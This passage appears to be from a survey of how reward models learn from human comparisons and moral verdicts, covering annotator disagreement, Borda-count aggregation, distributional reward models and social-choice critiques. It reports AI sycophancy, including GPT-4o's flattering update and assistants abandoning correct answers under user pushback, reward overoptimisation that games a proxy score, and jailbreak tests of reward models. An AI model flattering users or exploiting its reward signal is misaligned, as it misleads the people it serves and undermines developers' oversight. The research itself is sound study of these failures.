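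They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, and ambiguous requests for 20% and 22%. Annotators also disagreed because of aesthetic taste and the level of technical detail.

Moral questions appeared mostly in MultiPref, where 16% of the diverging pairs involved safety. In one such pair, the user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one reply listed some while the other rejected the idea. Another 20% compared two refusals, and 5% compared a refusal with a reply that complied. HelpSteer2 had no pairs in the first two categories, probably because few of its requests raised such issues.

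Errors were a factor in 14% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, or 5% to 6% of all pairs in each dataset. This category covers mistakes in the replies, such as invented facts, that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others did. It does not cover misclicks. If someone preferred the short reply but clicked on the long one, a researcher reading the pair later would probably attribute the disagreement to length. Mistakes that all the annotators shared do not appear. The sorting is also uncertain, since agreement among the three researchers who labelled the same pairs was only about 0.59, where 1 is perfect.

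Other researchers use reward models to look for bad labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) identifies the 10% of pairs in which the chosen reply had the smallest average advantage over the rejected one, and treats most of their labels as incorrect. Reversing or softening these labels reduced the damage they did to the reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses an independent reward model to check whether the "chosen" reply in public datasets scores higher than the rejected one. A code dataset had fewer mismatches than others, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

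Both methods treat a sincere minority choice as a mistake, because a reward model learns what most annotators prefer. Reversing the label on such a choice records the dissenter as agreeing with the majority. Reversing labels is safer for code, where someone can run the program to check it, than for the reply about disciplining a pet.

Random labelling errors reduce a reward model's confidence more than its accuracy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed 30% of the labels in several datasets, and the reward models kept most of their accuracy. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer one reply to another. After the reversal, 66% of the labels favour it (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), so it still scores higher, but the score gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66. In the experiment, the predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5, and did so fastest in two datasets, one of which was Bai and colleagues' data.

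Annotators' errors are often systematic. If hurried annotators tend to reward the longer reply, more data will only reinforce the model's bias toward length.

### Sixty annotators and forty

Disagreement can distort the scores even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the assistant writes the hospital visitor a stern reply (C) in addition to the soothing one (A) and the frank one (B). The stern reply tells her that she wronged her friend and must go back and admit the lie.

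Sixty annotators rank A over B over C. The other forty rank B over C over A, because they think false comfort is the worst answer. Each annotator compares all three pairs:

- A beats B by 60 to 40.
- B beats C by 100 to 0.
- A beats C by 60 to 40.

B therefore wins 140 comparisons, A wins 120 and C wins 40. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each reply's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If A's score is set at 0, B's is about 0.31 and C's is about −1.24. With these scores, the model predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, 78% prefer A to C and 82% prefer B to C. The actual figures are 60%, 60% and 100%.

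If the developers had collected only comparisons between A and B, A would have led by 0.41. Adding the stern reply, C, put B ahead, although no annotator changed their mind about A and B. This happened because forty annotators prefer C to A, while none prefer C to B.

The order also depends on how often each pair comes up. If annotators compare A with B twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A and B tie. If they compare them more than twice as often, A leads. In practice, these frequencies depend on which replies the language model writes and which ones the developers pair up.

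Now suppose the same hundred people give verdicts on the replies. The sixty call A and B acceptable but C wrong, because they find its sternness cruel. The forty call only A wrong.

| Reply | Comparisons won | Fitted score | Majority verdict | Soft label ("acceptable") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (soothing) | 120 | 0 | Acceptable | 0.6 |
| B (frank) | 140 | 0.31 | Acceptable | 1.0 |
| C (stern) | 40 | −1.24 | Wrong | 0.4 |

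Majority vote gives A and B the same passing label, even though forty people consider B wrong and nobody objects to A. Soft labels keep that difference and rank the replies in the same order as the reward model does. They do not record that the other sixty annotators prefer A to B, because they accept both.

Soft labels also don't record who agrees with whom. In this example, the people who accept A are exactly those who reject C. The same shares could come from forty annotators who accept everything, twenty who accept A and B, and forty who accept only B. A classifier would learn the same numbers from both populations, although the original one has two opposed groups and the other has strict and lenient people.

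The reward model's scores have no threshold below which a reply counts as wrong, so they don't show that forty annotators would accept C or that the same forty object to A. B, the only reply that everyone accepts, scores highest, and a developer might well choose it on purpose. But here B scores highest because of the mix of comparisons, and with a different mix the same annotators would have produced a model that scores A highest.

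### Preference learning as an election

The reversal in this example is a case of a general result. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input, including the annotator's identity, values and mood, and the question the annotator was answering. They proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count.

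An option's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another option. In a three-way election, ranking options by this average gives the same order as awarding two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. The frank reply has 40 first places and 60 second places, so it gets 40 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 140 points, the same as its number of pairwise wins.

At the best fit, each option's predicted total wins equal its actual total wins. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its predicted total is also higher. Ranking the options by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by actual wins.

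The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any option any score. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. The theorem describes the target of training, so an actual model can rank the options differently.

Borda count takes no direct account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company whose assistant helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Although their preference is mild, they outvote the students who need the information to be able to afford college. Mentioning the grant would produce the higher average benefit, and a model trained on ratings of how useful each answer is would learn that average.

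Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no training method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons, because a choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. If the differences between annotators are spread in the same way over every option, the learned order usually matches the average, and treating disagreement as noise is harmless. Problems arise when some replies are more divisive than others, as the soothing reply is.

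Giving weight to strong feelings is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that averaging is always better than Borda count.

Under Borda count, annotators can also gain by lying about their preferences. Suppose the sixty annotators who prefer the soothing reply pretend to prefer the stern reply to the frank one. The soothing reply still wins 120 comparisons, but the stern reply now wins 100 and the frank reply falls to 80, so their favourite comes first. It would have come first even if just 21 of them had lied. Paid annotators rarely have a reason to do this, but users who rate an assistant's replies on a political topic might.

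### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply. One version predicts an average (μ) and a spread (σ), which together describe a bell curve. The probability of a preference is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

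The bell-curve version can fit the hospital example almost perfectly. Suppose the soothing reply (A) has an average of 1.1 and a spread of 4, while the frank reply (B) averages 0.1 and the stern reply (C) averages 0, each with a spread of 0.02. The model then predicts that 60% prefer A to B, 61% prefer A to C and nearly everyone prefers B to C. A's large spread marks it as the reply on which people differ. C's small spread does not show that sixty annotators call C wrong and forty call it acceptable, because all of them prefer B to C.

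Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. A reward model trained on both halves of the data is not given information about whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The test also used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful reply. Each jailbreak was paired with one safe reply and one harmful one, and a reward model failed if it scored the harmful reply higher.

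An ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness failed on 52.4% of the jailbreaks. One trained only on harmlessness failed on 3.7%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. One trained on both failed on 25.1% and was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness.

The distributional models did detect the mixture. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in scores came from the replies themselves rather than from hidden differences. For the bell-curve version, that share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined.

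When replies were scored by their average, the distributional models failed on more jailbreaks than the ordinary model, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Siththaranjan and colleagues then scored each reply by a pessimistic estimate, a level it would exceed 99% of the time. Failures fell to 20.3% for the bell-curve version and 13.4% for the version with fixed levels, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at about 66%. This works because a harmful but helpful reply gets high scores in one half of the data and low scores in the other, so its pessimistic estimate is low.

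The pessimistic rule is a moral choice as well as a technical one. In the hospital example, it scores the soothing reply at about −8.2, below even the stern one, because forty people object to it. The rule is sensible when people object that a reply helps with a crime, but harder to defend when they object that a reply was too kind.

Comparisons also leave the size of the spread uncertain. If the developers multiply every average and every spread in the example by ten, the predictions do not change, so comparing a spread of 4 on one question with a spread of 4 on another means little. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity by giving single replies coarse quality labels, like those used for OPRM, to put the bell curves on a common scale. Where a dataset lacks such labels, the method gets them from another reward model or a language model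 acting as judge. These verdicts on single replies supply information that the comparisons could not.

### Can a reward model detect a split?

In principle, a single score could also reveal disagreement, since a divided population should produce a small gap between two responses' scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models with eight billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, some on every annotator's label and others on only the majority's choice. They then looked at 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

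Models trained on majority labels were more confident than models trained on all labels. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, they gave their preferred reply an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the others. Even when most annotators had called a tie, the majority-trained models gave their preferred reply an average probability of 0.66. Training on all labels lowered confidence on all types of pairs, but the models still treated pairs on which annotators diverged much like pairs on which they agreed.

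Zhang and colleagues measured how well models detected divisive pairs using AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and two larger public reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49. The gaps between the rewards these models assigned therefore did not help predict where annotators would disagree.

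*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a related result for verdicts. In HateXplain, a dataset of posts that three people each labelled for hate speech, training on the majority label made models overconfident near the line between "hateful" and "offensive". A 2–1 split in HateXplain may also mean that one person misread the post. The paper extends its result to reward models only as a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues' results support part of that hypothesis, since their majority-trained models were also overconfident. The same results suggest that keeping every label is not an easy fix, because it did not make the splits detectable.

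Zhang and colleagues had more success with models that predict a distribution. Their bell-curve version learns from the strength of each preference (slight or significant) as well as its direction, and scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5 scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models picked the preferred reply about as accurately as ordinary reward models, between 66% and 68% of the time. A score of 0.65 is an improvement, but a developer who used the model to remove divisive pairs would still miss many and remove many that aren't divisive.

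Language models used as judges also picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed. When annotators disagreed over whether the assistant should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the reply that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both replies refused, it preferred the one that criticised the user's request or morals 65% of the time and the one without such criticism 25% of the time. An assistant that refuses without criticising the user would therefore lose points on a benchmark that uses this judge, although people disagree about which kind of refusal is better.

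### Newer methods for divided opinions

A single bell curve cannot represent two camps of raters, because it puts most of its weight in the middle, where there may be no ratings. The rating probabilities in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* can avoid this by putting weight on both ends of the scale. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also predicts distributions that can have several peaks. It compares them with the ratings HelpSteer2's annotators gave, and finds that the predictions had several peaks more often on examples where people disagreed more. This is better evidence that the shapes are right than higher accuracy on pairs would be, since that accuracy does not depend on the shape.

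Other researchers reduce the influence of doubtful pairs. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for chatbots that play fictional characters, a task where even experts struggle to say which reply is better. It subtracts a margin from the score gap before calculating the loss. The margin is large when, by the model's estimate, the chosen reply is much more natural than the rejected one, and negative when the rejected reply is more natural. If the gap is 1, the pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27 without a margin, 0.73 with a margin of 2, and 0.05 with a margin of −2.

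Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the Bradley–Terry model at ranking preferences. Their method gives less weight to labels that a language model rates as unlikely. That should reduce the effect of mistaken labels if the language model is good, but it also reduces the influence of annotators with unusual tastes. For training pairs without human labels, the researchers kept those on which the model was confident and, where it was least confident, changed the rejected reply, for example by making it less fluent. This makes the pairs easier to learn from and leaves fewer in which the two replies are similar in quality.

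A third approach is to fit a separate reward model to each group or person. In the hospital example, one model for the sixty and another for the forty would represent the two views exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a method called PAL, which places people and replies in a shared space and scores replies according to a person's or group's position in it. The idea comes from political science, where similar models place legislators on a left-right scale.

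Developers who want a single assistant still have to combine the groups' preferences. They can maximise the average reward across groups, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes as a utilitarian rule. That may require knowing which annotator gave which label, and datasets often don't record it. Another option, MaxMin-RLHF, is to do as well as possible for the group that fares worst. In the hospital example, this would probably favour the frank reply, which is the first choice of the forty and the second choice of the sixty.

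*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods of this kind can still select one answer where several would be acceptable. It cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, as evidence that what people want from an assistant depends on who they are and on the context. An assistant could give the visitor both views and let her decide, but a reward model learns to reward that answer only if annotators prefer it to the one-sided replies.

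Fitting a good model to each person may not be enough either. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) notes that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be hard to train against, because its scores don't show an untrained policy which small changes would help. The system would then serve people with such models poorly, even though developers had measured their preferences accurately. The paper's method trains first on the users whose models are easy to train against, then uses the resulting behaviour as a starting point for the harder ones. It achieved between 1.2 and 2.1 times the user satisfaction of the best alternative, and with twelve users it took 1.1 hours of training, compared with 2.6 for the standard method. The users were programs with fixed preferences for how a simulated robot should run or hop. People who disagree about a lie are less predictable, and may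 change their minds after reading the other side's reply.

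## What has been said against reward models as a way to learn moral judgments?

A reward model fitted to a single group or person is still meant to capture what people prefer. Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to learn. Others accept preferences as the target but argue that training fails to capture them, because annotators reward flattery or because the language model learns to exploit the reward model's score.

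### Preferences and values

The most developed criticism of using preferences as the target is *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024). It challenges what it calls preferentism, the assumptions that preferences represent people's values well enough, that rational people and machines maximise the satisfaction of preferences, and that developers should align AI with the preferences of one or more people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in RLHF to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose.

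Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference only ranks two options, and that people form it by applying richer concepts, such as honesty or helpfulness, that both describe and evaluate. Suppose two annotators choose the frank reply to the hospital visitor. One thinks lying is always wrong, and the other thinks the friend needs the truth because she has decisions to make about her treatment. If the friend had only hours to live, the second annotator might choose the soothing reply, but a reward model can't learn from their identical labels which way to generalise.

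People may not rank some options at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not think they are equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would decide it, and for many people it wouldn't. A reward model gives each option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. Christiano and colleagues dropped the video clips that their annotators couldn't compare.

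Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the training data for RLHF mostly aren't preferences in the everyday sense. Annotators compare replies by a given standard, such as how well each one follows the instructions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these comparisons "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. Someone can judge a frank reply to be better advice while knowing that, if she had asked for the advice herself, she would rather have read a soothing one. On their account, RLHF teaches an assistant an approximation of standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and developers are wrong to say that it aligns a model with people's preferences.

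They would therefore make the standards the explicit target and fit them to each system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant leaves hard choices to the user and doesn't presume to know what she wants. It puts her values ahead of her immediate requests when they conflict, and it may refuse to help her harm others. The people a system affects should negotiate its standards, or developers should at least work out what those people would agree to. For the hospital visitor, these norms would probably favour a reply that sets out the case for honesty and the case for comfort, then lets her decide.

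If annotators already judge replies by norms, this argument is partly an objection to the language developers use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single score works well enough where people readily trade their values off against each other, as in planning a trip or buying groceries. Role norms leave many moral questions open, too. "Respect the user's values" doesn't settle whether to tell the visitor that she did wrong, and someone still has to compare replies to find out which one meets the norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can agree on general norms more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. They are probably right, but partly because general norms postpone the hard cases. These replies don't undermine their practical warning that a score learned from one kind of judgment, such as how well a reply follows instructions, is a poor guide to other kinds.

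According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. An annotator who likes a chatty cocktail recipe counts as much as one who rejects a reply as cruel. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that the comparison data stay fixed while users and their norms change. Developers can collect new comparisons, but only if they notice that the old ones are out of date.

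*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, goes further and rejects aggregated preferences as a target even when they are coherent and locally legitimate, because it holds that such preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. It proposes a minimum standard based on what people want from AI on reflection, which includes accuracy instead of flattery and honesty instead of validation. The proposal still depends on someone's account of what those wants are. It is strongest where people's considered wishes clearly differ from their immediate reactions, as with flattery.

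### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in ways its developers don't want, for example by agreeing with a user who is mistaken. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now several generations old. They asked for feedback on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem, sometimes adding "I really like" it or "I really dislike" it. The assistants gave more positive feedback on the same text when the user claimed to like it.

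In other tests, when the researchers replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also often repeated a user's false claim about who wrote a famous poem, though they could name the poet when asked directly.

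Sharma and colleagues tested whether annotators had encouraged models to echo users' beliefs by analysing the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the annotators' choices from those features alone. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, along with qualities such as truthfulness.

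The presence of any one feature changed the probability that annotators chose a reply by at most about six percentage points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of only 0.24. But training pushes an assistant toward replies with higher scores, and a small bonus for agreement can decide between two replies that are otherwise equally good.

Sharma and colleagues examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared a reply that persuasively agreed with it to replies that corrected it. The reward model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who judged without internet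 access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

These results show that the reward model is imperfect, but not that optimising against it always increases sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 replies with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while two kinds increased during reinforcement learning. The assistant was already sycophantic before that stage, so human comparisons can't be the only cause. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input made it select less sycophantic replies. The model had evidently learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

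The best-known failure involved a different kind of feedback, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI blames an additional reward signal based on these ratings for weakening the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

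A thumbs-up is closer to a verdict than to a preference, because the user judges one reply on its own. The user is also the person being flattered, whereas Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers judged replies to someone else. If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, the episode is stronger evidence against using the recipient's approval as a moral guide than against using trained annotators' comparisons of replies. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers warned that the model seemed slightly "off", but it did well in A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, and OpenAI went ahead anyway.

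Newer measurements suggest that preference data favor agreement in some cases but not others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three datasets, including Bai and colleagues' comparisons and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. It scores how much each reply validates the user, taking into account whether the user's claim was sound. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more flattery in preferred replies than in rejected ones across four datasets. They also found that users can prefer and trust flattering advice about their personal relationships.

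Researchers can check a reply about a misconception against the facts. They can't do this for the hospital visitor's question, so if the assistant agrees with her, they can't tell whether the reply is flattery or sincere moral judgment. Without deciding whether the lie was wrong, they could give the assistant the same story twice, once from a visitor who is proud of her lie and once from a visitor who is ashamed of it. The tone of the replies could reasonably differ, but if the moral assessment changes, it depends on the user's mood.

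### When the score keeps rising and quality falls

A reward model stands in for human judges, and a language model trained against it for long enough finds replies that the reward model scores differently than the judges would. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the problem worsens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

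Measuring reward model overoptimisation with human annotators would have needed a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised replies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

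The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues described the curve with a distance d, which measures how far the choice of replies has moved from the original language model's. Technically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a system that writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest score:

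d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α measures how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The peak comes at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the gain has gone. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the figures are:

| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
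| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it at 60,000, so the fit at the far end was a real prediction. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but its formula has the logarithm of d in place of d inside the brackets.

Choosing the replies that a reward model scores highest favors both good replies and replies the model overrates. If the model's scoring errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of any gain in score reflects better replies. This slows improvement but doesn't reverse it, at least when the errors are well behaved. Quality falls mainly when high scores go to replies unlike any in the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length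 after extra words have stopped helping.

The same could happen with reassurance in moral advice. Annotators may rightly prefer a warm reply to a visitor who feels guilty, and the reward model may learn to score warm replies highly. A language model trained hard to maximize that score might then reassure everyone, including a visitor who wants to hide a diagnosis so that her friend won't change her will.

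Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but over-optimised by about the same amount. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model only had the effect of stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their formula supports the common practice of collecting fresh comparisons on the new model's replies and training a new reward model at intervals. They estimate that this reduces the second kind of failure but not the first.

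*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices as a proxy for true quality, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well. Overoptimization therefore occurred even without a reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of preference data to the law. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label training data for models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the new law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

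All three studies use an AI model as the final judge of quality. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, this model always labelled the same reply in a given pair as better, so the labels contained no disagreements or misreadings. They point out that their curve also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what people really want. A developer who could see the judge model's score, called the gold score, would stop optimizing at its peak. For moral questions, the nearest substitute for that score is to ask people about the finished assistant, and these people may be as easy to flatter as the annotators were.

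### Whose preferences count

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) separates problems that better practice could fix from limits that require something other than RLHF. It counts representing a diverse society with a single reward function among the limits. Its 32 authors include Carroll, who co-wrote the critique of preferentism, and Siththaranjan and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that a reward model in effect combines preferences by Borda count. Because of this overlap, the three papers support one another less than papers by three separate teams would.

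If training a reward model works like an election, then social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's rankings into one decision, should apply to it. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule for turning everyone's rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet three modest demands together. The group must prefer one option to another when everyone does, its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may dictate the result. In the hospital example, adding a stern reply changed the order of the soothing and frank replies, which violates the second demand.

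Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work that takes this approach, including proofs that alignment methods violate desirable properties of a voting rule under certain conditions.

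Developers have mostly hired whoever could do the work of giving feedback. In a voluntary survey that InstructGPT's developers ran, the annotators who replied came mostly from the United States or South-East Asia, and three quarters were under 35. InstructGPT's annotators also followed the developers' instructions, as Stiennon and colleagues' annotators had, so the resulting preferences are partly the company's. A more representative panel would not remove that influence.

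A representative panel isn't always what the task needs either, since a majority can share a prejudice. For judgments of harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing the annotators most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm, or giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. In one of their examples, copyright holders might deserve a veto over a model that writes copyrighted stories, even though most users would enjoy it. The people most affected aren't always available, though. Advice about lying to a dying friend affects the friend more than the visitor or any annotator, but she won't be labelling replies.

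The best reply to these criticisms is that every method of making collective decisions has the same problem. Parliaments and juries also violate at least one of Arrow's conditions, and people use them anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the rule a developer uses to combine labels from the standard that makes an outcome right, so an imperfect rule can still be the best available means to a good standard. Critics can fairly demand that developers choose the rule deliberately and defend it, since in the usual reward model the loss function sets the voting rule by default.

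### Can anyone read a reward model's moral views?

Delphi's critics could type in an act and publish the answer, but the companies behind the main assistants don't let the public query their reward models. People can question the assistant, but its answers also reflect its original training and the later stages of fine-tuning, so a bad answer doesn't show which answers the reward model scored highly.

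Researchers with access to a reward model can learn more than this suggests. They could write one reply that calls the visitor's lie wrong and another that calls it acceptable, and see which scores higher. The replies would have to match in length, warmth and detail, or the difference in score might have nothing to do with the lie. Sharma and colleagues instead predicted annotators' choices from 23 readable features. Their model got 71.3% of held-out choices right, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%). Much of what the annotators rewarded can therefore be put into words. But such features describe average tendencies across thousands of conversations. Researchers can learn from them that annotators liked agreement, but not what the annotators thought about lying to the sick.

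Developers can reply that rubrics and written principles, such as those in *Constitutional AI*, make the moral content public again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider training on written principles a step in the right direction, partly because ordinary people can debate principles more easily than training data. Conitzer and colleagues note that the question of social choice then arises in writing the principles, since somebody must still combine different people's views into one set.

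A published principle states what a developer intends, but the model may learn something else. OpenAI had already published its principles in the Model Spec when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* names honesty among its principles. A forum thread that reproduces OpenAI's announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), includes the company's explanation that it taught models to apply the principles partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings were the signal that went wrong. The written principle didn't prevent the failure, but it gave everyone a standard for recognizing it as a failure.

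Rubrics show more of the moral content of a particular score, because a reader can see which criteria earned points. But the judge applying the rubric is usually another language model. If a rubric awards two points for "does not excuse dishonesty", a reader can dispute that criterion but must still trust the judge's decision that the soothing reply excuses the lie, or check it by hand.

### Which objections apply to a moral classifier?

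The question of whose judgments count applies equally to Delphi, because its developers chose the datasets, and with them the annotators, whose verdicts it learned. Talat and colleagues raised much the same objection when they complained that Delphi could only mimic its annotators. The Norm Bank's verdicts date from 2021 or earlier, so it is as much a snapshot as any set of preference comparisons.

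The objection about values applies partly to Delphi. Verdicts such as "it's rude" use rich concepts that a bare preference lacks, but like preferences, they don't record reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the Delphi preprint as an example of the hope that a model will learn moral reasoning by imitating moral judgments. They doubted this partly because strong language models in 2024 still struggled to reproduce people's judgments on subtle questions. Models have since become very good at predicting everyday American norms, which weakens that part of the case. Better prediction of familiar cases doesn't address the rest of it, which concerns questions so far from past human experience that there are no judgments to imitate.

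On visibility, Delphi does better than a reward model, though only its answers are open to inspection, and not its reasons.

Sycophancy is a smaller problem for moral classifiers, because annotators who label an act such as "telling a sick friend that she looks better when she does not" have no user to please. A classifier loses this advantage if its input includes the asker's opinion or mood. When people ask general models for moral verdicts, the emotional tone of the question already changes some of the answers.

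Finally, over-optimisation occurs only when something searches for high scores. A classifier that only answers questions isn't subject to such a search, but it would be if developers trained a language model to write text that the classifier rates as good. The search might find errors like Delphi's approval of genocide "if it creates jobs". The fact that a probability can't exceed 1 wouldn't prevent this, because a terrible sentence can still score 0.99.

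## What happens when verdicts and comparisons are converted or combined?

A moral classifier gives a probability for a single act, while a reward model gives a score that is meaningful only relative to other scores. Researchers have still trained moral models on comparisons, used verdicts as scores, and combined both kinds of label in one loss.

### The arithmetic of converting

Suppose 70% of annotators call one act "okay" and 50% call another act "okay". If a researcher randomly draws one verdict on each act, the first act is judged okay and the second wrong in 35% of draws (0.7 × 0.5), and the reverse happens in 15% (0.3 × 0.5). The other half are ties. If the researcher drops the ties, the first act wins 70% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.35/0.15), about 0.85.

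If 70% of annotators call one act "okay" and 50% call another "okay", the gap between the two acts' scores is the difference between their log-odds, ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.5/0.5). The same rule works for any two shares. A classifier that gives "okay" a probability of p therefore already provides a score, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero where annotators split evenly.

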